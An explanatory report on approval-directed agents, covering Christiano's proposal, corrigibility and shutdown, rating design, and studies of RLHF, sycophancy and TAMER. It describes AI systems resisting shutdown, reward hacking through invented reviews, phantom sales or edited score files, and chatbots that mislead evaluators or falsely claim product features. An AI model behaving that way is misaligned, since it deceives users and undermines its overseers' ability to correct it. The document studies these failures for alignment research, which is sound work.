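# Approval-directed agents: AI systems that choose each action by predicting how an overseer would rate it

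## What an approval-directed agent is and why it was proposed

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses each action by predicting how a human overseer would rate it. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the design in 2014 in the essay *Approval directed agents*. The essay describes an artificial agent, Arthur, and its human overseer, Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available option if he thought about it at length, then takes the option with the highest estimate. Arthur will often be unsure how Hugh would rate an option, so the estimate is an expected rating, which is the average of the ratings Hugh might give, weighted by their probability.

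Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, because Arthur usually predicts them instead of asking for them. The advantage for Hugh is that he can oversee many Arthurs while spending his time elsewhere. Arthur can also act on what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought, even about decisions too minor for Hugh to spend that long on. Arthur does not contain a copy of Hugh. When Christiano announced the idea on the forum LessWrong, in *Recent AI safety work*, a reader asked how such an agent would differ from an upload of the human. The reply, apparently Christiano's, was that the agent no more simulates a person than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe, and that both just predict as well as they can.

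Christiano was offering an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which picks actions for their expected effect on some outcome it pursues. Most writers on AI safety then had this kind of agent in mind. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explains in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* why it worries people. He imagines two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe, one by searching through possible continuations and the other by looking up each position in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays well, but the table program loses to almost anyone. When we call an agent goal-directed, we predict that it will behave like the searching program and find ways to reach its goal in situations nobody prepared it for. One such situation is a human trying to turn it off. An agent that is off achieves nothing, so a capable agent with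 a long-term goal has a reason to prevent the shutdown. If the goal is even slightly wrong, the agent ends up working against the people who set it.

### One decision, three designs

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI assistant to raise sales. The assistant could move the umbrellas to the door before a rainy week, cut prices on slow weekdays, post fake five-star reviews, or record sales that never happened and refund them after the quarter closes.

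| Action | Real extra sales over the year | Extra sales in the ledger when the quarter closes | Rating the owner would give (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the umbrellas | $2,000 | $2,000 | 0.8 |
| Cut weekday prices | $5,000 | $1,000 | 0.4 |
| Invent reviews | $9,000 | $3,000 | 0.05 |
| Enter phantom sales | $0 | $20,000 | 0 |

A goal-directed agent trying to maximize the year's sales computes the first column of figures, the forecast of what each action would do to sales, and posts the invented reviews. The owner's dislike of fraud matters only if it would affect sales. If she would find and delete the reviews, the forecast drops, so the agent has a reason to post them where she won't look.

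An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns which actions to choose by trial and error. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number the designer set up to track success, which here is the day's takings according to the ledger. An *episode* is a run of actions with a beginning and an end, here one quarter. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives an action for each situation, or *state*, it may meet, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the whole episode. Many training methods do this by estimating the *value* of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state until the episode ends. They then score an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the state it leads to, so early actions get credit for later results. The invented reviews earn nothing on Monday, but they lead to a state (a shop with glowing reviews on its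 page) from which the agent collects more reward in the following weeks.

The phantom sales score highest by the same arithmetic, if a trial run happens to produce them. The owner meant the ledger to represent sales, but the training process doesn't take her intention into account. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score through behavior its designer would reject. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, mentions a purer case, in which an agent exploits a bug in the simulator where it trains.

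An approval-directed agent computes the last column, predicting how the owner would rate each action after careful thought, and so it moves the umbrellas. Sales still matter, but through her judgment. She rates moving the umbrellas highly because she expects them to sell, and she can look as far ahead as she likes. The weekday price cuts show the drawback. They would bring in more than moving the umbrellas, but the owner doubts it, so the agent doesn't make them unless longer thought would change her mind. Christiano acknowledged this limit from the start, writing that an action has to look good to both Arthur, the agent, and Hugh, the overseer.

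A commenter on Shah's essay asked whether "do what the owner would approve of" is just another goal. The reply, evidently from Shah, gave up the phrase "not goal-directed" but still distinguished agents that pursue other agents' goals. In the shop example, an agent whose goal was to collect high ratings next month would be fully goal-directed, and it could gain by flattering the owner or editing the file that holds her scores. Christiano's rule instead ranks Monday's actions by how she would rate each of them *as an action*, and she would rate editing the file badly. People disagree about whether that is enough to protect her from manipulation.

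### The claimed advantages

Christiano made large claims for this design, and he made them by argument, without experiments.

One advantage of approval-direction is that the designer does not have to settle on a goal in advance. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal might never correct it on its own. Nor might it correct a flawed decision theory (the principle by which it turns beliefs into choices), prior (what it believes before seeing any evidence) or treatment of infinite quantities. *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano's follow-up from about a year later, compares an agent that maximizes a utility function U with one that maximizes V, where V(a) is the extent to which the human operator would, on reflection, consider an action *a* good. The agent that maximizes U acts on the flaws in its foundations. If an approval-directed agent's working theory recommends something recognizably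 repugnant, that action scores low on V, so the agent does not take it.

In the follow-up, Christiano also considers the objection that this approach may only move the old difficulties elsewhere. Someone still has to define V, including who counts as "the operator" and what counts as "reflection", and build the machinery that maximizes it. He answers that these problems differ from the ones that rational agency raises, and that goal-directed designs face close counterparts of them anyway. That is a reasonable defense of the comparison, though V still has to be defined.

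The shutdown argument is simpler. Alignment researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it allows people to correct it and turn it off. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an agent that also keeps its users informed and in control. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he writes that when the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer prefers it to, without special machinery or carefully balanced incentives. The earlier essay considers a harder case, in which an agent has strong instructions to turn off but estimates that it could serve its users better by staying on. A goal-directed agent would act on that estimate and stay on, while an approval-directed agent would consider it only to the extent that it would sway the overseer.

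So the agent accepts being switched off only if it predicts that the overseer would approve. Christiano grants that a user might, on reflection, make exceptions for extreme cases. The agent would then act on those exceptions, which he regards as the intended behavior. The argument also assumes that the agent predicts the ratings correctly, but he thinks the relevant predictions are easy. An agent doesn't need a fine-grained model of a person to guess that she wants the robot to stop when she presses the button, or that she would object to a plan to disassemble her brain for the information in it, an example he borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

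Later work by others partly supports the argument. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), myopic goals, which look at most one time step ahead, are often corrigible but perform worse, and methods such as MONA, which trains agents one step at a time, recover only some of the lost performance. The abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version adds that the existing literature had not specified any goal that was both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. On that reading, Christiano was right about the off switch but had not shown that an approval-directed agent could perform as well as the alternatives.

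Christiano also claimed that an approval-directed agent can help to repair its own design, because the overseer has preferences about that design too. If Hugh would approve of a search for flaws, Arthur searches for them, and with Hugh's approval it may change its decision procedure, its way of reasoning or even its overseer. This differs from the usual expectation, which Christiano traces to Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, that nearly any advanced system will protect its utility function from modification because a changed agent would stop pursuing the present goal. The 2017 essay extends the argument to agents that slightly misunderstand Hugh's preferences. Such an agent can still work out that he would want it to understand them better. Christiano compares it to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm, rather than on a balance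 beam.

Christiano observes that approval-directed systems inherit their stability or instability from their overseers. The rule doesn't protect against a change that Hugh approves by mistake. If that change replaces Hugh with another overseer, his later regret won't affect Arthur's choices.

The last claim is that an approval-directed agent's failures would be mild and correctable. If Hugh felt apathetic and judged proposals only superficially, Arthur would do mediocre work, and somebody would notice and could fix the problem. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal, by contrast, has a motive to hide the mistake, because it would lose that goal if corrected. Christiano grants that Arthur would also hide a mistake if Hugh deliberately approved of actions that conceal it. But an apathetic overseer is an easy test case, because his ratings carry little information. A single harmful action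 with a mistakenly high predicted rating would go to the top of Arthur's list, and critics dispute that such errors would lead only to mediocre work.

### Relatives of the idea

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, dismisses iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the family of training schemes that Christiano later put forward for building approval-directed agents. Byrnes still thinks there might be something to the intuition behind them. He illustrates it with an AI that avoids lying to its supervisors because they would not want it to lie, but he offers no plan for building such an AI.

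Christiano uses "act-based", the term in his title, for a family of designs that act on the user's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent's own conduct, and leave distant outcomes to the user. Besides approval-directed agents, the family includes imitation learners and narrow value learners. An imitation learner takes the action the user would take or would tell it to take. In the shop, it does whatever the owner would have done that Monday, so it may never try a good display that she would have admired but not thought of. A narrow value learner infers the user's immediate aims and serves those. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives the example of a system that learns its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious value learner would learn its user's preferences about the far future well enough to keep pursuing them after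 the user's death.

The approaches in this family can overlap. Christiano points out in *Learn policies or goals?* that an agent seeking the approval of alien overseers could watch them, infer what they value, and help them get it. Inferring values from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. The approval-directed agent would treat the inferred values as an approximation and depart from them wherever it predicted that the aliens would object to the result.

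Christiano also ties his proposal to *indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Pablo's *Indirect normativity*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. *Superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes it as giving the AI good instructions for figuring out what you value. Approval-direction is also indirect, but it relies on judgments of actions, while more ambitious versions rely on judgments of whole futures. To judge a future on reflection, a person might have to consider billions of years and worlds as foreign to us as ours would be to the first farmers.

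Rating an action requires far less of the overseer. Christiano gives the example of an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer could find out which with enough investigation, but to guide the agent she only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what the agent knows. For that, she needs at least as much evidence and thinking time as the agent has. Christiano hoped to meet this requirement by starting with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthening both together. He called it a big open question whether people with AI assistance could stay well enough informed.

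## The rating: what the overseer is asked and whether the answer is what they want

An approval-directed agent chooses well only if the rating it predicts reflects what the overseer wants, so the wording of the question matters. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano makes the question concrete by giving the agent a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The agent uses this system to predict how its overseer, Hugh, would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide.

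The shop owner may not have seen the weather forecast or counted the umbrellas, but the agent predicts what she would say if she had. The designer could also name a different overseer, such as the owner together with her accountant, by changing a few words of the question. Christiano treats the case where the designer can state the question in words as the easy one. He is less comfortable with an agent that has only examples of past ratings, because it has to infer the question from them.

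### How long the overseer should think

A chess player may like one move at first glance and prefer another after an hour's analysis. Both preferences concern the next move, but she would want a helper to act on the second. Alignment researchers call the second a *preference on reflection*, and Christiano wants the agent to act on preferences of this kind.

Christiano worries, though, that someone who reflected for a very long time might reach a surprising answer. The process could change their priorities, make them care less about the real world, or persuade them that they are living in a simulation. He doesn't expect his own values or beliefs to drift far in a few hours of thought, because that is close enough to ordinary life, and the outcome is also easier to predict. He suggests the question could even specify a few hours at his own desk under completely normal conditions.

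A few hours would not be enough to judge a whole future. Christiano argues in *Abstract approval-direction* that a person would first have to learn more than humanity now knows, become radically wiser, and settle what kind of society we want.

A few hours may be too short to judge even a single action, for instance when the overseer has to decide whether to approve a reactor design. Christiano's plan to strengthen overseers gradually is meant to help, because small changes are easier to predict. He also points out that if developers train the agent on real ratings, somebody has to actually do the thinking, at least for the training examples. He gives week-long sessions between people and AI systems as an example of what is feasible, but a hypothetical question could ask for far more extensive reflection.

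### What the numbers should mean

Christiano's basic advice to Hugh is to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. In simple settings, Hugh can give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. If Arthur always knew how Hugh would rate each action, those two ratings would be enough, and Arthur would do what Hugh would have told him to do. The scale includes values between 0 and 1 because Arthur is usually unsure of Hugh's rating.

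Christiano gives an example of what can go wrong. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. The table compares two ways Hugh could rate Arthur's options. The ratings in the lower half are illustrative.

| Hugh's way of rating | Action | Rating if the bridge would hold (99%) | Rating if it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
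|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1, the other 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Take a detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings follow the value of the result | Cross | 1 | −100 | −0.01 |
| | Take a detour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other, Arthur crosses, because an action's expected rating is then the probability that it is the best one, regardless of how bad a mistake would be. If Hugh instead rates each action by the value of its result, Arthur takes the detour. With these figures, he does so whenever Hugh would rate a collapse below −9.

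Christiano suggests two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. One is to rate the decision by what Arthur knew when he made it, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. Arthur has a 1% doubt, so he expects a poor rating for crossing even if the bridge is sound. The other is to make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for too much caution. Both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering.

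The second remedy has a drawback that Christiano does not discuss. A rating of −100 doesn't fit on a scale from 0 to 1. Hugh can make it fit by adding 100 to every rating and dividing by 101, which leaves the order of the expected ratings unchanged. A safe crossing is then still rated 1, a collapse 0, and the detour about 0.999. Arthur still takes the detour, but its expected rating is now only 0.009 higher than that of crossing, so a small error in predicting Hugh's ratings would be enough to send Arthur over the bridge.

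Hugh can also give his highest rating to Arthur stopping to ask him what he wants. Christiano recommends that in high-stakes settings Hugh sometimes make Arthur do this even when Arthur knows the answer. Arthur will then also ask when he only thinks he knows.

### What the overseer has to know

In the bridge example, the problem arose because Hugh knew more than Arthur, and a better way of rating fixed it. The problem is harder to solve when the overseer knows less than the agent. Christiano illustrates why with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond.

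Suppose the agent's evidence implies a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A and a 30% chance that it is in box B. If the overseer has the same evidence, she rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, and the agent takes A. If she knows where the diamond is, she will rate one box 1 and the other 0. The agent doesn't know which box will get the 1, but it thinks there is a 70% chance that A will, so its expected ratings are again 0.7 and 0.3. But suppose she has seen only a misleading label, which leads her to give B a 60% chance. The agent then predicts a higher rating for B and takes it, although its own evidence favors A.

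So the overseer needs to know at least what the agent knows, and anything more is optional. The reason is a standard result in probability, the law of total expectation. Let I be the agent's information and J the overseer's, where J includes everything in I. If she rates each action at its expected value given J, the agent's prediction of her rating is

E[ E[value of the action | J] | I ] = E[value of the action | I].

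Here E[X | I] means the expected value of X given the information I. Someone better informed may estimate a higher or lower value than you do, but if you expected their estimate to be higher on average, you should already have raised your own. Predicting the judgment of a better-informed overseer is therefore as good as estimating the value directly.

The equation holds only if her ratings are expected values. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, the agent predicts the probability that each action is the best. This doesn't matter with the diamond, because every wrong box is equally bad. On the bridge, one mistake is much worse than the other, and the extra knowledge that should have been harmless leads Arthur to take the risk.

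### Whose decision theory the agent follows

The same law underlies a result in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019). Christiano had claimed that an approval-directed agent can leave questions of decision theory to its overseer, and Oesterheld worked out when that is true.

His test case is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Under *evidential decision theory*, your choice is evidence about what the predictor did, so taking only the opaque box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. *Causal decision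 theory* counts only what your choice can cause. Your choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

In Oesterheld's model, the overseer scores the agent's choice by estimating how much good it does, and the agent chooses the action it expects to score highest. Each may use either causal or evidential decision theory. Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and that the agent has already formed a picture of the world and makes only one decision.

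If the overseer sees which boxes the agent took but not how much money it got, her decision theory determines which boxes the agent takes, because she has to estimate the money from the choice. If she reasons evidentially, she scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000, so an agent that wants a high score takes one box, whichever decision theory it uses itself. If she reasons causally, she gives taking both boxes the higher score, and the agent takes both.

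If the overseer sees the money before she gives the score, she has nothing left to estimate, so her decision theory makes no difference. The agent has to work out for itself which choice is likely to leave it with more money, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

Oesterheld concludes that the overseer can settle such questions only if she scores the action before she observes anything new about its results. He adds that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If she looks at both the action and its results, her decision theory and the agent's have to agree. Christiano's claim therefore depends on how the designers collect the scores, and according to Oesterheld, Christiano considers it crucial that the overseer looks only at the action.

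Oesterheld also describes a problem for an overseer who believes in causal decision theory. Once the agent has taken both boxes, she agrees that the opaque one is probably empty, so her most accurate estimate of the money is the evidential one. But if she uses that estimate as the score, the agent will learn to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To get the behavior she wants, she has to give a score that differs from her own estimate. Hugh faces a similar choice on the bridge, because a rating is meant to guide the agent, and accurately reporting which action turned out best can guide it badly.

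### Whether people's ratings match what they want

Real people often don't know what they want or don't rate accordingly, although this report has so far assumed that the overseer does both. The rating a person gives on the spot can differ from the one she would give on reflection, and either may not reflect what is good for her. Christiano's rule uses the rating on reflection, but most of the available ratings were given on the spot.

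Much of the evidence comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots. People rate or compare answers, a *reward model* learns to imitate their judgments, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model serves much the same purpose as the predictor in an approval-directed agent.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing. The researchers used two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write their own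 tests and run the code. All the judges earned more for correct judgments, and none knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task | Rise in approval after training | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
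| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. The evaluators put in no less effort, using their full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training than on the earlier ones. The question-answering model had become better at arguing consistently for wrong answers and inventing plausible-sounding evidence. The programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the few tests an evaluator had time to write.

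In the question task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing quick ratings with considered ones, and the gap between them grew after training.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that ordinary training was responsible. They found that the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500 before the model received them. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had also worked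 without the full passage. Chandna and colleagues responded that those judges had other aids that the reward models lacked.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% at the end of the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. They did find that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

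The evaluators did make mistakes, but the criticism weakens the claim that standard training, done competently, produces answers that mislead people to this extent. It also fits Christiano's condition that the overseer must know at least what the agent knows. The original reward models lacked the information needed to recognize a correct answer, so they could reward only plausibility. But the new experiment gave the passages to both models at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from giving them to the reward model.

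### Ratings before and after the results are known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the rater cannot yet know whether the advice was good. A customer asks a shopping chatbot about three products, and only the chatbot can see a table of their features. Her rating at the end of the conversation partly reflects how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by what it tells her.

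The researchers trained some chatbots on ratings given right after the conversation and others on ratings given after the rater had learned how the purchase turned out. In training, another language model played the customer and simulated the outcome. The researchers measured what was good for the customer with a *true utility*, which is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest available price for a suitable product divided by the price paid.

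Training on immediate ratings made satisfaction rise steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the products had it when neither did. The chatbot trained on later ratings told the customer that none of the products had it.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each person chatted, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

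| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that served its customers and one that misled them. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, a customer's immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with her true utility.

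A rating given after the outcome differs from a rating on reflection. A customer who thought for several hours without seeing the product table would still not know that the television lacked 8K resolution. She needed more information, which she could have had before the purchase. Letting scores depend on results also has risks, and an overseer who could see the table wouldn't need to wait for the results.

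### Ratings that reward agreement

In the studies above, the raters were short of time or information. Flattery can work even on someone who has plenty of both. Researchers call a chatbot *sycophantic* if it agrees with users, flatters them or avoids challenging them when disagreeing would serve them better.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the model had become noticeably flattering. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Chandna and colleagues doubt the laboratory result, but they accept that models in commercial use have learned to mislead people. They attribute this to training on feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid annotators.

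Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how users rate a less agreeable assistant. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Two sycophantic versions were instructed to agree with the user, one mildly and the other even at the expense of the facts. The fourth had no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge. After a simulated user repeatedly pushed them toward a wrong answer, the objective version had 81.9% of its answers correct, the version without special instructions 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

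The researchers then had 200 people each discuss topics such as a four-day workweek with one of the four versions and rate it on five-point scales. The objective version got the lowest ratings. It averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. For satisfaction it averaged 3.76, against 4.41 for the version without special instructions, and for trust 3.73 against 4.26. In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

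Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the version without special instructions, but that version was already quite agreeable. It matched the user's stated opinion in 72% to 80% of test cases, compared with the 50% expected of a neutral model.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. They also couldn't separate agreement from tone, and perhaps the objective version was just less pleasant when it disagreed. Sycophancy is also difficult to measure. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), phrasing the user's message as a question rather than an assertion can make a substantial difference, and researchers typically rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human perception.

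Other studies suggest that sycophancy can harm the people who like it. Naveed and Fain summarize work by Cheng and colleagues in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues also found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than other people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

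Yet Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they want from AI. People seem to reward something different in the moment from what they say they want in general.

### Which of these failures an approval-directed agent inherits

An approval-directed agent whose predictor is trained on ordinary user ratings inherits all of these failures. Looking only one step ahead doesn't prevent them, because a flattering answer or a false claim about a television gets its high rating immediately.

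Christiano's question is better because it is about how an overseer who understands the situation would rate the action. The customer would rate the false claim about 8K resolution badly if she saw the product table, so an agent that correctly predicted her informed rating would not make the claim. The design can therefore avoid failures caused by missing information. But if everyone who supplies the predictor's training examples is as uninformed as the customers in the experiment, the predictor has little evidence of what an informed customer would say.

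A few hours of thought would probably also help with mistakes made under time pressure, such as those of the evaluators who had three minutes for a long passage. It is less clear whether it would help with flattery. The survey answers about truthfulness give some reason to think people would rate an honest assistant more highly on reflection, but Naveed and Fain asked for ratings right after the conversation, so their study didn't test this. A developer could also choose an overseer other than the user. Someone reading a reply addressed to another person has less reason to enjoy its compliments, though she can still fall for a bad argument, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did.

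Even an informed and patient overseer makes mistakes. Christiano acknowledges that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. To address this, Christiano proposes *internal approval-direction*, which applies the rule to the agent's steps of thought as well as its outward actions. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions he would misjudge, so the agent wouldn't run one.

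None of this protects an overseer whose considered judgment is bad for her. Someone who has thought for hours about a quarrel with her sister may still want an assistant that takes her side, and may be worse off for having one. An approval-directed agent that predicts her approval correctly will take her side, because it chooses actions based only on what she would approve of, not on her welfare.

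## How the agent predicts the rating and what its errors do

An approval-directed agent sees few real ratings, and hardly any that the overseer has thought about for hours. Otherwise, it relies on a predictor, a model that estimates what rating the overseer would give. The predictor will sometimes be wrong, and the resulting harm depends on both how often it is wrong and how the agent uses its predictions.

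### Ways to get a predictor

Christiano's easiest case is a question-answering system, which the agent uses to predict Hugh's rating of each available action. The system draws on what it has already learned about people, so nobody has to collect ratings first. Its answers are hard to check, though, because Hugh will never spend hours thinking about most of the questions. Christiano also considered the opposite case, a system that can assign probabilities only to mathematically precise statements, such as statements about what a given algorithm will output. The designer would then have to define Hugh's approval as an algorithm. Christiano expected real systems to fall in between, sharing some but not all of our concepts.

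If the designer can't state the question at all, the agent has to learn from labeled examples, and *Approval directed agents* describes a loop for this. Arthur keeps a model that predicts what his sensors will report at each time and how Hugh would rate each possible action at that time. At each step he takes the action with the highest predicted rating and records what his sensors report next. Hugh may then rate any action at any time, including actions Arthur never took, and Arthur updates his model. If Hugh enters nothing, the loop continues. On Friday, for example, the shop owner could rate Monday's umbrella display 0.8 and the invented reviews, which the agent never posted, 0.05.

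Christiano says a clever enough agent would eventually learn that "approval" means whatever the overseer later enters. He claimed that the agent would still make no effort to manipulate those entries, but Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, disputed this with two examples of wireheading (an agent seizing control of its own score). Christiano would not use this approach where the stakes are high, but he thought it was already practical for small decisions. For example, he had recently written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labeled some cases "method A" or "method B", trained a model to predict his label, and had the program ask him for more labels when the model was unsure.

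Christiano later published a more detailed scheme on the website Arbital, in *Concrete approval-directed agents*. It uses two learning systems, a proposer and a challenger. Each time the agent must act, the proposer suggests an action. In 99% of cases, the agent takes it. In the other 1%, the challenger decides whether to object. If it doesn't object, the agent takes the action and the challenger scores 0. If it objects, a human operator reviews the proposal, with help from other approval-directed agents if she wants it. She gives the proposer a score between −1 and 1 for the action and gives the challenger a score for the objection. The agent doesn't carry out the challenged action, and the proposer must suggest another.

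Training adjusts the proposer toward actions that score well when someone reviews them and ignores rounds without a score, so the proposer learns to choose as if every action would be reviewed. No part of this scheme outputs a predicted rating. Oversight takes little of the operator's time, because only about 100 out of 10,000 actions reach the challenger, and the operator sees only those the challenger objects to. But if the proposer suggests something terrible, there is a 99% chance that the agent does it before anyone looks. Christiano acknowledges that people can learn from failures in this way only if the failures aren't catastrophic.

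### An early working system

Six years before Christiano's essay, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) described an agent that learned to predict a person's feedback and then took the action with the highest predicted feedback. The name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals, such as by pressing a button. The agent treats each signal as a label for the action before it and ignores actions that got no signal.

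Knox and Stone tested a simple prediction model on Tetris, describing the board by 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. The agent represented an action by how it would change these features, multiplied each change by a learned weight, and added the results to predict the reward. When the trainer's signal differed from the prediction, the agent adjusted each weight in proportion to the error and to how much its feature had changed.

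Knox and Stone's TAMER agent maximized only the immediate reward from its trainer, not the sum of future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects when she judges it, which is also the reasoning behind approval-direction. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) accordingly treats TAMER as a method of learning from human approval, alongside the paper's own method, which builds on Christiano's proposal.

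Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained the Tetris agent. The table compares this agent with agents that learned from the game's score.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its best | Training games needed for that |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
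| Cross-entropy method | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned Tetris much faster than its competitors, but most of the competitors eventually played far better. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent more. Knox and Stone attribute this limit mainly to the way the model updated its weights, and suggest that 22 features may also be too few to represent a person's judgments. If they are right, a weak predictor limited TAMER's play, and the experiment doesn't show how well an agent could play on human approval alone.

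Knox and Stone also had to deal with trainers whose standards changed. People who train animals reward rough attempts at first and later expect more, and earlier research had found that people are similarly inconsistent when they reward software. A move that earned praise in the first game may earn nothing in the third, so Knox and Stone gave recent feedback more weight than old feedback. In Christiano's version, the predictor is meant to predict what the overseer would think after hours of reflection. That judgment should change less from day to day, but the training examples would still come from people whose standards drift.

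### Why choosing the highest prediction selects errors

In Tetris, a prediction error leads to a badly placed piece. As an example of what errors can do elsewhere, suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions and the overseer would rate every one of them 0.5. Its predictor is right on average, but each prediction is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two-thirds of the predictions fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction, which is the one the predictor overrates most. On average that prediction is about 0.82, although the overseer would rate the action 0.5, the same as all the others.

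The more actions it compares, the larger the error it finds:

| Number of actions | Average prediction for the chosen action | Rating the overseer would give it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

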